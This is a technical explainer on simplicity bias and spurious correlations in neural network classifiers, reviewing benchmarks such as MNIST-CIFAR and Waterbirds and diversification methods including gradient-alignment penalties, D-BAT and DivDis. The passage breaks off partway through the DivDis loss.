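# Methods that make neural networks use more than the simplest predictive feature

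## Why networks rely on one simple feature, and how remedies are tested

Ordinary training of a neural network classifier, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts the network's weights by gradient descent to lower the average loss over labeled training examples. The loss measures how wrong each prediction is. Most datasets offer more than one way to lower this average. In photographs of cows and camels, the animal's shape predicts the label, but so does the ground, because camels mostly stand on sand and cows on grass. Any property of the input that predicts the label is a feature. Shape is a core feature because it predicts the label both in training and wherever people will use the model. The ground is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training photographs but not in new ones where, for example, a camel stands on grass.

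The average loss does not distinguish the two. A network that depends only on the ground can reach a low loss and score well on held-out photographs of the same kind, yet fail on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which comes from a different distribution than the training set. Gradient-trained networks also tend to rely on the simplest predictive feature and make little use of complex ones, a known tendency called simplicity bias. Some remedies are meant to make one network, or several together, use more of the available features, which is called diversification. Others are meant to shift a network's reliance directly to the core feature.

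### Simplicity, and the MNIST-CIFAR experiment

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gave a definition of "simple", a word the field had used loosely. It defines a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of linear pieces needed in the decision boundary of a classifier that predicts the label as accurately as possible from that feature alone. Suppose the feature is a single number. If all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, one linear piece, a cut at zero, is enough. If the negative examples fill a middle band and the positive ones lie on both sides of it, the classifier needs two cuts, and the paper calls the feature a 3-slab. A 5-slab has five alternating bands and needs four cuts.

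They then built datasets with 50 coordinates, one linear and the rest 5-slabs, each enough on its own for perfect accuracy. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all learned to rely only on the linear coordinate. The networks had enough capacity to learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy on them once the linear coordinate was removed. Using 249 slab coordinates with a single linear one didn't change the result, nor did other optimizers, other activation functions, dropout or a penalty on large weights.

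Shah and colleagues proved the result for a simplified dataset, and the proof shows where the bias comes from. The first coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1. The second is a 3-slab, which is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 with equal probability for positive ones. The other d − 2 coordinates are noise. Early in training, every example has a positive loss and so contributes to the gradient. Along the first coordinate, these contributions all have the same sign and add up. Along the second, the contributions from positive examples at +1 and −1 have opposite signs and nearly cancel. By the time the first coordinate classifies almost everything correctly, little loss remains, and the weights on the second have hardly moved from their small random starting values. In a network with one hidden layer of k units, the weights on the first coordinate end up near 2/√k in size, while those on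 the second are at most of order 1/(√(dk)·log d), smaller by a factor of at least about √d.

Their MNIST-CIFAR experiment applies the same design to images. Each image places a handwritten digit from MNIST and a small color photograph from CIFAR-10 one above the other. In all 50,000 training images, one class pairs a zero with an automobile and the other pairs a one with a truck. The digit corresponds to the linear coordinate and the photograph to the slabs, but only by analogy, because Shah and colleagues do not count the linear pieces needed to tell a truck from an automobile.

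They test which half of the image a trained network uses by randomizing one half at a time. First they replace the digit in each test image with one drawn at random from the dataset, keeping the photograph and label unchanged. The digit now carries no information about the label, so a network that depends on digits alone should perform at chance. Then they do the same to the photographs. They measure performance by AUC, which is how well the network's outputs rank images of one class above those of the other, with 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance.

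In four standard image classifiers (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121), the AUC fell from 1.00 to between 0.50 and 0.54 with random digits, but stayed at 1.00 with random photographs, which also hardly changed the distribution of raw outputs. The result held for two other choices of digits and photograph classes. Later experiments extended the design to collages of four image blocks.

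The digit is arguably the slightly better predictor, since GoogLeNet reaches only 95.4% accuracy on the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues also tried a synthetic dataset in which the simple feature is clearly the worse predictor. Its linear coordinate permits 95% accuracy, while its 7-slabs permit 100%. They searched 180 combinations of training settings for each architecture. The best networks scored between 94% and 95% on test data, and randomizing the linear coordinate reduced their accuracy to chance.

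Networks can still learn a complex feature when the simple one leaves enough undecided. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) paired each digit with two kinds of photograph and let the photograph determine the label. For example, training images with a 1 showed either an automobile or a cat. The trained network used the digit to narrow the label down to two candidates and the photograph to choose between them. On test images that combined digits and photographs freely, it classified 99.73% of those with a 1 as automobile or cat, whatever they showed, and among these it labeled 99.00% of the dogs as cats. This result may differ from the one for the noisy linear coordinate only because the digit left more undecided. The linear coordinate gave the wrong label for about one example in twenty, and most of the networks reached training accuracies above 99% without using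 the slabs, presumably by memorizing the exceptions. In Du's data, the digit alone left half the labels undetermined, which is too many to memorize easily.

### Ensembles and adversarial training

An ordinary ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and combines their predictions. Shah and colleagues tested whether the members learn different features, using a dataset whose linear coordinate permits 75% accuracy and whose slabs permit 100%. Ensembles of 3, 5 and 10 networks all stayed at 75%, because every member relied on the linear coordinate and misclassified the same examples. On a second dataset, which had only equally simple slabs, different starting weights did lead members to use different coordinates, and ensembles of 5 and 10 improved accuracy by roughly 15% and 20%. Random restarts therefore spread the members across equally simple features but do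 not push any of them toward a harder one. All of this evidence comes from synthetic data, but it explains why later methods that train several models add a loss term that forces the models to differ.

Adversarial training fared little better. It trains a network on inputs with small, deliberately harmful changes, so that such changes no longer flip the prediction. On MNIST-CIFAR it raised accuracy under attack from about zero to at least 98%, yet Shah and colleagues report that the networks remained insensitive to the photograph. (Their table for this experiment has accuracies near 0.5 under the heading "CIFAR10-randomized", which would mean the opposite. The text and the AUC results both contradict that heading, so it is probably a slip for the digit.)

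A cleaner, synthetic test used ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs. A classifier that used all twenty could withstand changes of size up to 0.62, compared with 0.30 for one that used only the ten simpler 5-slabs. Adversarial training produced robust networks for changes up to 0.25. At 0.30 and above, where the networks would have needed the 7-slabs, their accuracy fell to chance.

Shah and colleagues found that only a different starting point helped, and only partly. When they took a network that had already learned slab features and trained it on data that included the linear coordinate, the network relied on both.

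It is unclear how far this carries over to natural data. Shah and colleagues themselves call it a hypothesis that real spurious features tend to be simple. Simplicity bias does no harm if the simple feature is the core one.

### Why every remedy needs outside information

Suppose two people each train a classifier on MNIST-CIFAR, one to recognize digits and the other to recognize vehicles. Their training sets are identical because the digit and the vehicle in each image always correspond to the same label. If they run the same algorithm with the same random seed, they get the same network. When a test image pairs a zero with a truck, the two people want opposite answers, so the network's prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Over a set of such images, its accuracies on the digit and vehicle tasks add up to 100%, and no algorithm can raise that sum. An algorithm biased toward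 complex features would do better on the vehicle task but worse on the digit task.

This argument also applies to diversification, but diversification makes the remaining problem smaller. If training yields one model that uses the digit and another that uses the photograph, someone still has to choose between them, but that choice takes far less information than training a model from scratch.

Training examples in which the spurious feature is wrong help in practice, but in principle the difficulty remains. *ZIN* (2022) proves a theorem about data pooled from several environments with no record of which example came from where. For any process that generates such data from one set of core and spurious features, a second process generates exactly the same distribution of inputs and labels from a different set. Suppose that in a collection of bird photographs, the species always matches the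 label and the background matches it 95% of the time. The labels may describe the birds. But the same images and labels could result if a careless annotator labeled the habitats with a 5% error rate and someone then pasted in a bird to fit each label. In that case, the background would be the core feature. We reject the second explanation because of what we know about how people label bird photographs, which is not in the dataset.

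Each remedy therefore relies on something beyond the original training data. The most direct addition is group labels, which record each example's combination of label and spurious feature. Annotators must know what the spurious feature is before they can label it. A less demanding option is unlabeled target data, which are inputs from the distribution where the model will be used, or from a similar one. These inputs may contain combinations missing from the training data, such as zeros with trucks. An algorithm can look for models that disagree on these inputs, but it cannot determine which model is right without labels.

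A few target labels can settle that. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) assumes a related resource, a small dataset in which all groups have equal size. Prior knowledge requires no annotation. An engineer may know that backgrounds are irrelevant, or may assume, perhaps wrongly, that whatever the network learns first is spurious.

A method's reliance on group labels can be easy to overlook. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) describes many methods that train without group labels but still need them for model selection, the choice among trained models or hyperparameter settings.

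### Complete and incomplete correlation

In MNIST-CIFAR the correlation is complete, meaning the spurious feature agrees with the label in every training example, but in most natural datasets it is incomplete, and a minority of examples break the pattern. Which methods can work depends on whether the training data contains such counterexamples.

Methods that give exceptions more weight have no effect when the simple feature is completely correlated with the label, because there are no exceptions. Methods that look for a first model's mistakes have the same problem, since a network that uses only the digit makes no mistakes on MNIST-CIFAR. Retraining the last layer on balanced data also requires counterexamples, although these can come from a held-out set.

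Methods that train models to disagree, by contrast, were designed for complete correlation, and LaBonte and colleagues observe that they underperform when the correlation is incomplete. A high score in one setting is therefore weak evidence of a high score in the other.

### Groups, worst-group accuracy and the benchmarks

The standard test for incomplete correlation comes largely from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They divide a dataset into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, measure accuracy in each group, and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. Average accuracy hides the failure because the groups where it occurs are small.

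Their best-known dataset, Waterbirds, asks whether a picture shows a waterbird or a landbird. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set 95% of the birds of each class appear on the matching background. LaBonte and colleagues list the four groups:

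| Training group | Images | Share of training set | Label the background suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | Correct |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | Wrong |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | Wrong |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | Correct |

The two middle groups are the minority groups, meaning that they are rare in training and their spurious feature points to the wrong label. Together they contain 240 of the 4,795 images. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on this training set and 0% in its worst group.

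Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet50 by ERM, starting from pretrained weights, and measured 97.3% average test accuracy but only 60.0% in the worst group. That is a serious failure, but it also shows that the network had learned a good deal about birds, unlike the MNIST-CIFAR networks, which relied entirely on the digit. The ResNet50 classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, yet it did not learn to recognize new ones reliably. Having counterexamples in the training data is therefore not enough to solve the problem.

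Several properties of Waterbirds affect how informative its results are. Its validation and test sets split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, so the validation set contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Sagawa and colleagues did this to get stable comparisons, and they warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation data were as skewed as the training data. LaBonte and colleagues add that a method can improve its Waterbirds results simply by training on the validation set, without explicitly balancing groups, and that some Waterbirds labels are wrong. The spurious ratio, which is the share of images whose background matches their label, drops from 95% in training to 50% in the test set, so average test accuracy depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weight them by their training proportions.

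Four other datasets recur in this literature:

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether the person is blond; gender is the spurious feature, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither; words such as "never" and "nothing" are the spurious feature, because they turn up mostly in contradictions.
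- CivilComments contains online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, with the mention of a gender, religion or other identity as the spurious feature.
- Camelyon17 contains 455,954 pathology images in two classes, which *Reweighted Mixup for Subpopulation Shift* (2023) divides into 30 subpopulations by tissue slide.

The correlations in these datasets differ widely in strength. By LaBonte and colleagues' counts, about 58% of the toxic training comments in CivilComments mention an identity, against 38% of the others, a far weaker correlation than the 95% in Waterbirds. In CelebA the skew is one-sided, since blond men are rare but men and women are almost equally common among people who are not blond. ERM's worst-group accuracy also varies, though not always as the strength of the correlation would suggest. Sagawa and colleagues measured 41.1% on CelebA, lower than on Waterbirds,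 and 65.7% on MultiNLI, where average accuracy was only 82.5%.

CivilComments comes in two versions. One merges all the identities into a single feature, which gives four groups, and the other keeps the identities separate. LaBonte and colleagues choose not to compare worst-group accuracies between the two. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) still includes Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI among its benchmarks.

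## Penalizing models whose input gradients align

Shah and colleagues found that networks that differ only in their random starting weights tend to rely on the same simple feature. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) trained a set of models together and added a loss term that compares the models' input gradients and rises when two models respond to the same parts of the input.

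An input gradient is the derivative of a classifier's output with respect to its input. For each input coordinate, it gives how fast the output changes as that coordinate increases. On MNIST-CIFAR, a network that depends only on the digit has zero gradient at every pixel of the photograph, and a network that depends only on the photograph has zero gradient at every pixel of the digit. The dot product of the two gradients, which is the sum of their coordinate-by-coordinate products, is therefore zero. It is positive for two networks that respond to the same digit pixels in the same way.

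Comparing weights or hidden activations would be less informative than comparing input gradients. Two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order, so their weights may look unrelated. Their input gradients would still match, because both networks compute the same function of the same input.

### How the penalty works

Each model has two parts. All models share a feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector h. For photographs this is a pretrained ResNet, and h is its representation. Each model then has its own classifier, a small network with two hidden layers that turns h into a score for each class. The classifiers start from different random weights and train in parallel on the same batches. For classifiers gᵢ and training examples k, training minimizes

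Σᵢ (ERM loss of gᵢ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Σₖ ∇gᵢ(hₖ) · ∇gⱼ(hₖ)

The first part of the loss keeps every classifier accurate on the training labels. The second part sums the dot products between the gradients of each pair of classifiers' highest class scores with respect to h, over all pairs and all training points. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. Minimizing the penalty requires second derivatives, but the classifiers are so small that Teney and colleagues ran all their experiments on one laptop.

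Suppose an input has two features, x₁ and x₂, that both equal the label (+1 or −1) in every training example. A linear classifier w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has the gradient (w₁, w₂) at every input and reproduces the labels exactly when w₁ + w₂ = 1. If two such classifiers both use only x₁, each has the gradient (1, 0), and the dot product of their gradients is 1. If one switches to x₂, its gradient becomes (0, 1) and the dot product falls to 0. Both pairs fit the training labels exactly, so only the penalty favors the second pair.

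The two classifiers now agree on every training example and disagree elsewhere. Teney and colleagues explain why with a first-order Taylor expansion. Near a training point h₀, a classifier's output is approximately

g(h) ≈ g(h₀) + (h − h₀) · ∇g(h₀)

The ERM loss forces g(h₀) to be nearly the same for all classifiers. Subtracting one classifier's expansion from another's leaves

gᵢ(h) − gⱼ(h) ≈ (h − h₀) · (∇gᵢ(h₀) − ∇gⱼ(h₀))

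The disagreement grows with distance from the training point in any direction where the gradients differ. In the linear example, flipping the second feature at (1, 1) is a displacement of (0, −2). The first classifier's output doesn't change and the second's falls by 2, so they predict +1 and −1. Training required no example, labeled or unlabeled, in which the features conflict. For real networks, the expansion holds only close to a training point. An image with a different digit is not close, so the expansion makes disagreement there plausible but doesn't prove it.

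### Dot product or squared cosine

A plain dot product can also fall without either classifier changing the feature it uses. Two classifiers with the gradient (0.1, 0) still get the sign of every training label right and still use only x₁, but their product is 0.01. The penalty thus favors classifiers whose output changes little around the training points. The product can also be negative. The classifiers 2x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + 2x₂ both fit the training labels exactly, and their product is −4, lower than the 0 obtained when one classifier uses only x₁ and the other only x₂. Larger weights of opposite sign lower the product without limit.

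Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, had already used a measure with neither problem, the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients:

cos² = (∇f · ∇g)² / (|∇f|² |∇g|²)

They call two models f and g locally independent at a point if the small step that raises g the most leaves f unchanged. A step of size ε along ∇g changes f by about ε ∇f · ∇g. Their measure of dependence is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients, which is (∇f · ∇g)² divided by the gradients' squared lengths. Squaring makes a fall in f count as much as a rise, and the division removes the reward for small gradients. The measure equals 1 for the two classifiers with gradient (0.1, 0), 0.64 for the pair with product −4, and 0 for the clean split. If small random noise shifts the input, the cosine is the correlation between the resulting changes in the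 two outputs, so gradients at right angles mean that the outputs vary independently. If the input has D dimensions, at most D models can have gradients that are all at right angles to one another.

Ross and colleagues wanted to build better ensembles, and tested theirs on tabular data. In one test, they trained on the half of the examples closest to the origin and tested on examples from the other half. Their ensemble raised AUC over an ensemble of random restarts from 0.87 to 0.96 on one dataset and from 0.92 to 0.96 on another, but by no more than 0.01 on the remaining three. In predicting hospital deaths, it raised AUC from 0.684 to 0.711 with 1,000 training cases but gave no improvement with the full dataset of about a million, presumably because more data leaves fewer ways to fit it.

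The hospital models also differed in ways that doctors could interpret. Ordinary networks linked high creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, to a slightly lower risk of death, which confused the intensive-care clinicians. The networks relied instead on blood urea nitrogen, which indicates the same problem. When Ross and colleagues trained locally independent models, one of them linked high creatinine to a higher risk, as the clinicians expected.

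Teney and colleagues found that cosine distances did no better than the plain dot product, even though the squared cosine is the better measure in theory. They also found that rescaling the gradients to a common length didn't work. They concede that their penalty can shrink gradients as a side effect, which may be part of why it helps.

### Collages with four predictive blocks

The clearest evidence comes from an extension of MNIST-CIFAR. Each collage has four blocks: a handwritten 0 or 1 (MNIST), a 0 or 1 from a photographed house number (SVHN), a pullover or a coat (Fashion-MNIST), and an automobile or a truck (CIFAR-10). In all 51,200 training collages, the four blocks agree with the label. Each of four test sets keeps one block predictive and fills the other three at random, so a model scores above 50% only if it uses the predictive block.

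Teney and colleagues shrank the collages to 16 by 16 gray pixels and fed them to small fully connected networks without an extractor. They also trained the same network on collages in which only one block was predictive, to measure how well it could do on each block. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of the best model on each test set, so the four numbers in a row can come from four different models.

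| Training | MNIST | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 penalized models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 32 penalized models | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 96 penalized models | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Only this block predictive in training | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

All 32 ordinary models used the MNIST digit and ignored the rest. With the penalty, each of the other blocks was used by some of the models, usually one block per model. The best of the 32 models reached 61.1% on CIFAR-10. This network could reach only 68.7% on such tiny images, so that is about 60% of the possible gain over chance. On SVHN the share was 80%. Other regularizers barely helped. Dropout on the pixels, at its best setting, reached at most 54.9% on the three harder blocks, and spectral decoupling, which penalizes large raw outputs,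 stayed at chance.

More of the models used the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST blocks than the other two. When Teney and colleagues trained models one after another instead of in parallel, each new model used a different pixel of the MNIST digit, and none used another block.

### Photographs and drawings

The gains are much smaller on natural images. In the Biased Activity Recognition dataset (BAR), models classify photographs by which of six activities they show. Each activity appears in one kind of place in the training set and another in the test set, such as climbing on rock in training and on ice in the test. PACS contains seven classes of object in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. Models are trained on three styles and tested on the fourth.

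For both datasets, Teney and colleagues trained 64 classifiers on representations from the frozen ResNet extractor. Before taking the dot product, they multiplied each coordinate of the gradient by the value of the corresponding feature, which worked better on ResNet features. The table gives test accuracies in percent, and those for PACS are averaged over the four styles.

| Dataset and training | Single model, no selection | All 64 combined | Best of 64 |
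|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, ordinary | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| BAR, penalty on gradient size only | 63.7 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| BAR, penalty on alignment | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |
| PACS, ordinary | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.9 |
| PACS, penalty on alignment | 82.9 | 82.5 | 84.2 |

The middle row for BAR weakens the case for diversity. A penalty that only keeps each classifier's gradient small, without comparing classifiers, produced a best model as good as the diverse set's. Spectral decoupling also reached 67.0%. The diverse set does better only when the predictions of all 64 models are combined by vote.

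The comparison is more favorable to the alignment penalty on PACS. With art paintings as the test style, the alignment penalty raised the best model's accuracy from 85.7% to 86.8%, while the penalty on gradient size raised it only to 85.8%. Accuracy improved most on cartoons (from 78.7% to 81.1%) and did not improve on photographs.

### Models chosen with test labels

Teney and colleagues chose the "best" models in these results by their performance on the test set, using its labels. They also set the strength λ on OOD test data, and for PACS they used test accuracy to decide when to stop fine-tuning the ResNet. So even the results that don't involve selecting among models depend to some extent on test labels.

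They defend this by arguing that training should produce a varied set of models, and that choosing one is a separate step that can never be done with the usual kind of training data alone. They also argue that the best model's accuracy is the most that any selection method could achieve. They add that published methods for PACS were selected in a similar way, because researchers look at test scores while developing a method and rarely publish one that doesn't improve them. A review by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that such methods lost their advantage over ERM without tuning and early stopping on OOD data.

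This seems a fair comparison with 64 ordinary classifiers, since they had the same advantage, but it is less convincing as a comparison with methods that report a single model. The penalty also widens the range of results on PACS in both directions, so a badly chosen model can perform worse than one trained ordinarily. On BAR even the average model improves, but Teney and colleagues attribute that to the dataset, where the more complex features happen to be better.

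They checked whether the models that scored best on PACS paintings had merely been lucky on that test set. They used these models, without further training, to detect horses and people in VLCS, a separate collection of images. The AUC was 79.7% for the model from the diverse set and 74.6% for the ordinary one, and none of the other regularizers they tried exceeded 76.3%. Luck on PACS would not have carried over to VLCS, though the check covers only two classes.

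### What the penalty cannot guarantee

Orthogonal gradients do not ensure that any one model captures the whole core feature. Each model may mix core and spurious features if there are too few models, while too many may split the core feature, so that one model uses the front of a car and another its wheels. Teney and colleagues acknowledge both risks and offer no rule for choosing the number of models, though more than 64 seemed to help.

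The frozen extractor is another limit, since no classifier can use information that the ResNet has discarded. Training the extractor with the same penalty does not solve this, because it could output the digit twice, as h₁ and h₂. One classifier could then use h₁ and the other h₂, so their gradients would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a dot product of zero, although both classifiers depend on the digit. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) point out this loophole in *Predicting is not Understanding*. Applying the penalty to complete networks, with gradients taken at the pixels, would avoid it but require much more compute.

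Models can also satisfy a penalty on pixel gradients without using different features, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. If the linear example had a third coordinate x₃ that was zero in every real image, the classifiers x₁ + x₃ and x₁ − x₃ would have gradients (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). The dot product of these gradients is 0, but the classifiers give identical answers on every real image. This helps explain why the 2021 method needed so many models.

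### Fewer models, with unlabeled images

The 2022 paper closes this second loophole with another penalty. It uses unlabeled images to estimate the directions in which real images vary, with either principal component analysis (PCA) or a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them. Training then penalizes the distance between each classifier's input gradient and the nearest gradient made up of those directions. The paper also replaces the dot product in the alignment term with Ross and colleagues' squared cosine.

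On the collages, eight models trained with only the squared cosine penalty averaged 63.0% over the four test sets, compared with 62.5% for ERM. Using 1,024 models raised this to 71.9%, but judging by its gradients, each model depended on one or a few pixels. With the second penalty added, eight models averaged 76.2%. Four models were enough to cover all four blocks, and performance declined with more than 24 models, which is also the estimated number of dimensions in which the collages vary.

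These figures are not comparable with those of 2021, because the second paper used a smaller network and shrank the images for the collages with a different method. Eight models with the plain dot product averaged 73.7% in the first paper and reached 64.2% in the second. When Teney and colleagues repeated the 2022 experiment on ResNet features, they went back to the dot product because it worked better, and they write that they don't know why.

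Two optional steps help when the core feature has been split into pieces. The first turns off the penalties and trains each model further on its own version of the images, which shows only the pixels where its gradient is larger than any other model's. This raised average accuracy from 76.2% to 84.8%. The second step pools the pixels of the two best models, trains a new model on them, and repeats as long as accuracy rises. After three rounds the average was 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for networks trained on data like the test sets.

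Using fewer models requires more information. The unlabeled collages came from both the training and test sets, so they included the combinations of blocks that were missing from training. The pooling step also requires labeled OOD data to pick the best models. The 2021 method needed neither kind of data until it was time to choose a final model.

Camelyon17 provides a more realistic test, since its training and test images of tissue come from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues fitted 12 linear classifiers to the frozen features of a network that other researchers had trained on the dataset. ERM reached 68.4% at the test hospital, and the best of the 12 classifiers reached 82.5%. The ERM-trained network evidently contained useful features that its last layer did not use.

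That pair of numbers overstates the typical gain, however. The dataset's creators released ten such networks, which differ only in their random seed, and the pair comes from the one with the second-largest gain. Across all ten, the gain ranged from 0.9 to 15.1 percentage points, with a mean of 6.8. Final accuracy ranged from 63.7% to 84.3%, so the quality of the extractor mattered at least as much as the penalty. The classifiers that did best at the test hospital were usually not the ones that did best at the validation hospitals, although fewer than 1,000 labeled test images would have been enough to choose well.

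Results on GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, were mixed. For yes/no questions with uncommon answers, the accuracy of the best of three models improved from 66.5% to 72.5%. On the full set of questions, three models used different parts of the image but were no more accurate on uncommon answers.

### Diversity in other parts of the network

Input gradients also matter in security, because an attacker can follow a classifier's gradient to find the most damaging small change to an input. If all members of an ensemble share that direction, one attack may fool them all. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes misaligning the members' gradients as an earlier defense against such attacks. Its own method instead makes the corresponding layers of different models orthogonal.

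The doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) applies diversity losses to the models' representations and outputs. Teney and colleagues had rejected using representations because the coordinates of two networks do not correspond. Yunis avoids this problem by comparing which examples each network represents similarly, which doesn't depend on the order of the coordinates. In image classification, linear classifiers trained on the features of ensembles produced this way were substantially more accurate than those trained on the features of random restarts. In language modeling, none of the many variants of the loss that Yunis tried, on representations and on outputs, clearly beat random restarts on OOD text.

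## Training models to disagree on unlabeled data

Input-gradient penalties compare how models respond to small changes around the training examples. Unlabeled inputs allow a more direct comparison if they contain combinations of features missing from the training data, such as a zero with a truck in MNIST-CIFAR. A method can then train models that all predict the training labels correctly but disagree on these inputs.

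Two groups proposed this independently in 2022. Their losses measure disagreement differently, so they favor different models.

### D-BAT: opposing a first model

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train the models one after another. They call the method D-BAT, for "diversity-by-disagreement training". It begins with an ordinary ERM network, h₁, which on MNIST-CIFAR will depend on the digit. D-BAT then keeps h₁ fixed and trains a new network, h₂, from random weights. Each training step uses some labeled examples and some unlabeled inputs x, and adjusts h₂ to lower

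(ERM loss of h₂) + α Σₓ A(x)

The constant α sets the weight of the agreement term A. For two classes, 0 and 1, this term is

A(x) = −log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) )

where p₁(1) is the probability that h₁ assigns to class 1 for the input x, and p₂(1) is the probability that h₂ assigns to it. If each model picked its answer at random according to its own probabilities, the sum in the parentheses would be the chance that the two answers differ.

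Suppose both models give class 1 a probability of 0.9. The sum is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and A is 1.71. If h₂ gives class 1 a probability of 0.1 instead, the sum rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and A falls to 0.20. When h₁ gives one class a probability of 1, A is the usual classification loss for h₂ with the other class as the label. When h₁ gives each class a probability of 0.5, the sum is 0.5 whatever h₂ predicts, so the input has no influence on h₂.

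For more than two classes, D-BAT groups every class except the one a model predicts into a single alternative. Each additional model gets an agreement term averaged over the earlier ones. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, but this was unstable. On a two-dimensional toy problem, it produced two relatively simple models, but they were more complex than the pair trained one after the other, and neither was the simplest solution. The simplest solution is worth keeping because the simple feature may be the core feature.

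The method comes from domain adaptation theory, which studies how a model's error changes when the data distribution does. Suppose some model is right on both the training data and the new data. Nobody knows which one it is, but it must be among the models that fit the training labels. If the model in that set that differs most from h₁ disagrees with it on 30% of the new inputs, then h₁ can be wrong on at most 30% of them. Training h₂ is an attempt to find that most different model.

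### What the theorem assumes

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT works in a small idealized case. Each training example has two binary features, c and s, which both equal the label, so the training data contains only the input (0, 0) with label 0 and (1, 1) with label 1. The first model predicts c. The unlabeled data consists of the two missing combinations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), in equal shares. In this setting, the h₂ that minimizes D-BAT's loss predicts s and ignores c.

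The proof checks the four possible inputs. On (1, 0), the first model predicts 1, so the agreement term is smallest when h₂ predicts 0. On (0, 1), the term is smallest when h₂ predicts 1. The training labels fix h₂'s predictions for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). So h₂'s prediction equals s on all four inputs.

In this case, the labels and the requirement to disagree with h₁ fully determine h₂. With images, h₂ is much less constrained, even when the unlabeled data contains the new combinations that the theorem requires. For example, h₂ could learn to tell unlabeled images from training images and reverse its predictions from the digit only on the unlabeled ones. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when this is easier than learning another feature.

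### How much D-BAT improved accuracy

They tested pairs of models on six datasets, including Colored-MNIST, in which each digit has its own color in training and a random color in the test set. Two others pair a handwritten 0 or 1 with a picture, which comes from Fashion-MNIST (a coat or a dress) in one and CIFAR-10 (a car or a truck) in the other. Only the picture determines the test label. Office-Home contains images of 65 kinds of everyday object. The models were trained on its product photos and clip art and tested on ordinary photographs.

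The table gives average test accuracy in percent, first for a single ERM model and then for the better D-BAT model. The unlabeled data comes from the test distribution in the middle column and from a different distribution in the last column.

| Dataset | Unlabeled data like the test data | Other unlabeled data |
|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 12.3 → 90.2 | 27.1 → 90.1 (five digits only) |
| MNIST/Fashion-MNIST | 52.9 → 94.8 | 52.9 → 89.0 |
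| MNIST/CIFAR-10 | 50.0 → 73.3 | 50.0 → 58.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 → 93.1 | 80.3 → 88.8 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 → 88.7 | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4 → 51.1 | 51.7 → 51.7 |

On the first three datasets, which have complete correlation, ERM does little better than chance and D-BAT does much better. The gain on MNIST/CIFAR-10 shrinks from 23 points to 8 when the unlabeled images show frogs, cats and other classes instead of cars and trucks. For Colored-MNIST, the last column is a separate, easier task, because Pagliardini and colleagues removed the digits 5 to 9 from training and testing and used them as the unlabeled data.

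The Waterbirds figures are average accuracies, so they don't directly measure accuracy on the worst group. On Office-Home the single models hardly improve, perhaps because the dataset has no dominant spurious feature.

The most impressive gain on natural images is on Camelyon17, but it is unclear how much of it comes from disagreement. The best α was 10⁻⁶, the smallest value tried. Both parts of the loss have a slope of at most 1 with respect to the network's raw output, so at this setting an unlabeled image can influence h₂ at most a millionth as strongly as a badly misclassified training image. Pagliardini and colleagues argue that a small α suits unlabeled data that resembles the training data, because h₁ is then often right and pushing h₂ strongly to disagree would teach it errors.

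All these results also depend on using labeled validation data to choose between the two models. For Camelyon17, this data came from a different hospital than the test images, and for the other datasets, from the test distribution.

### DivDis: independent heads on one network

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train all their models at the same time. Their method, DivDis, uses one network that branches at the end into several output layers, called heads. Each head fᵢ makes its own prediction ŷᵢ, and training minimizes

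Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

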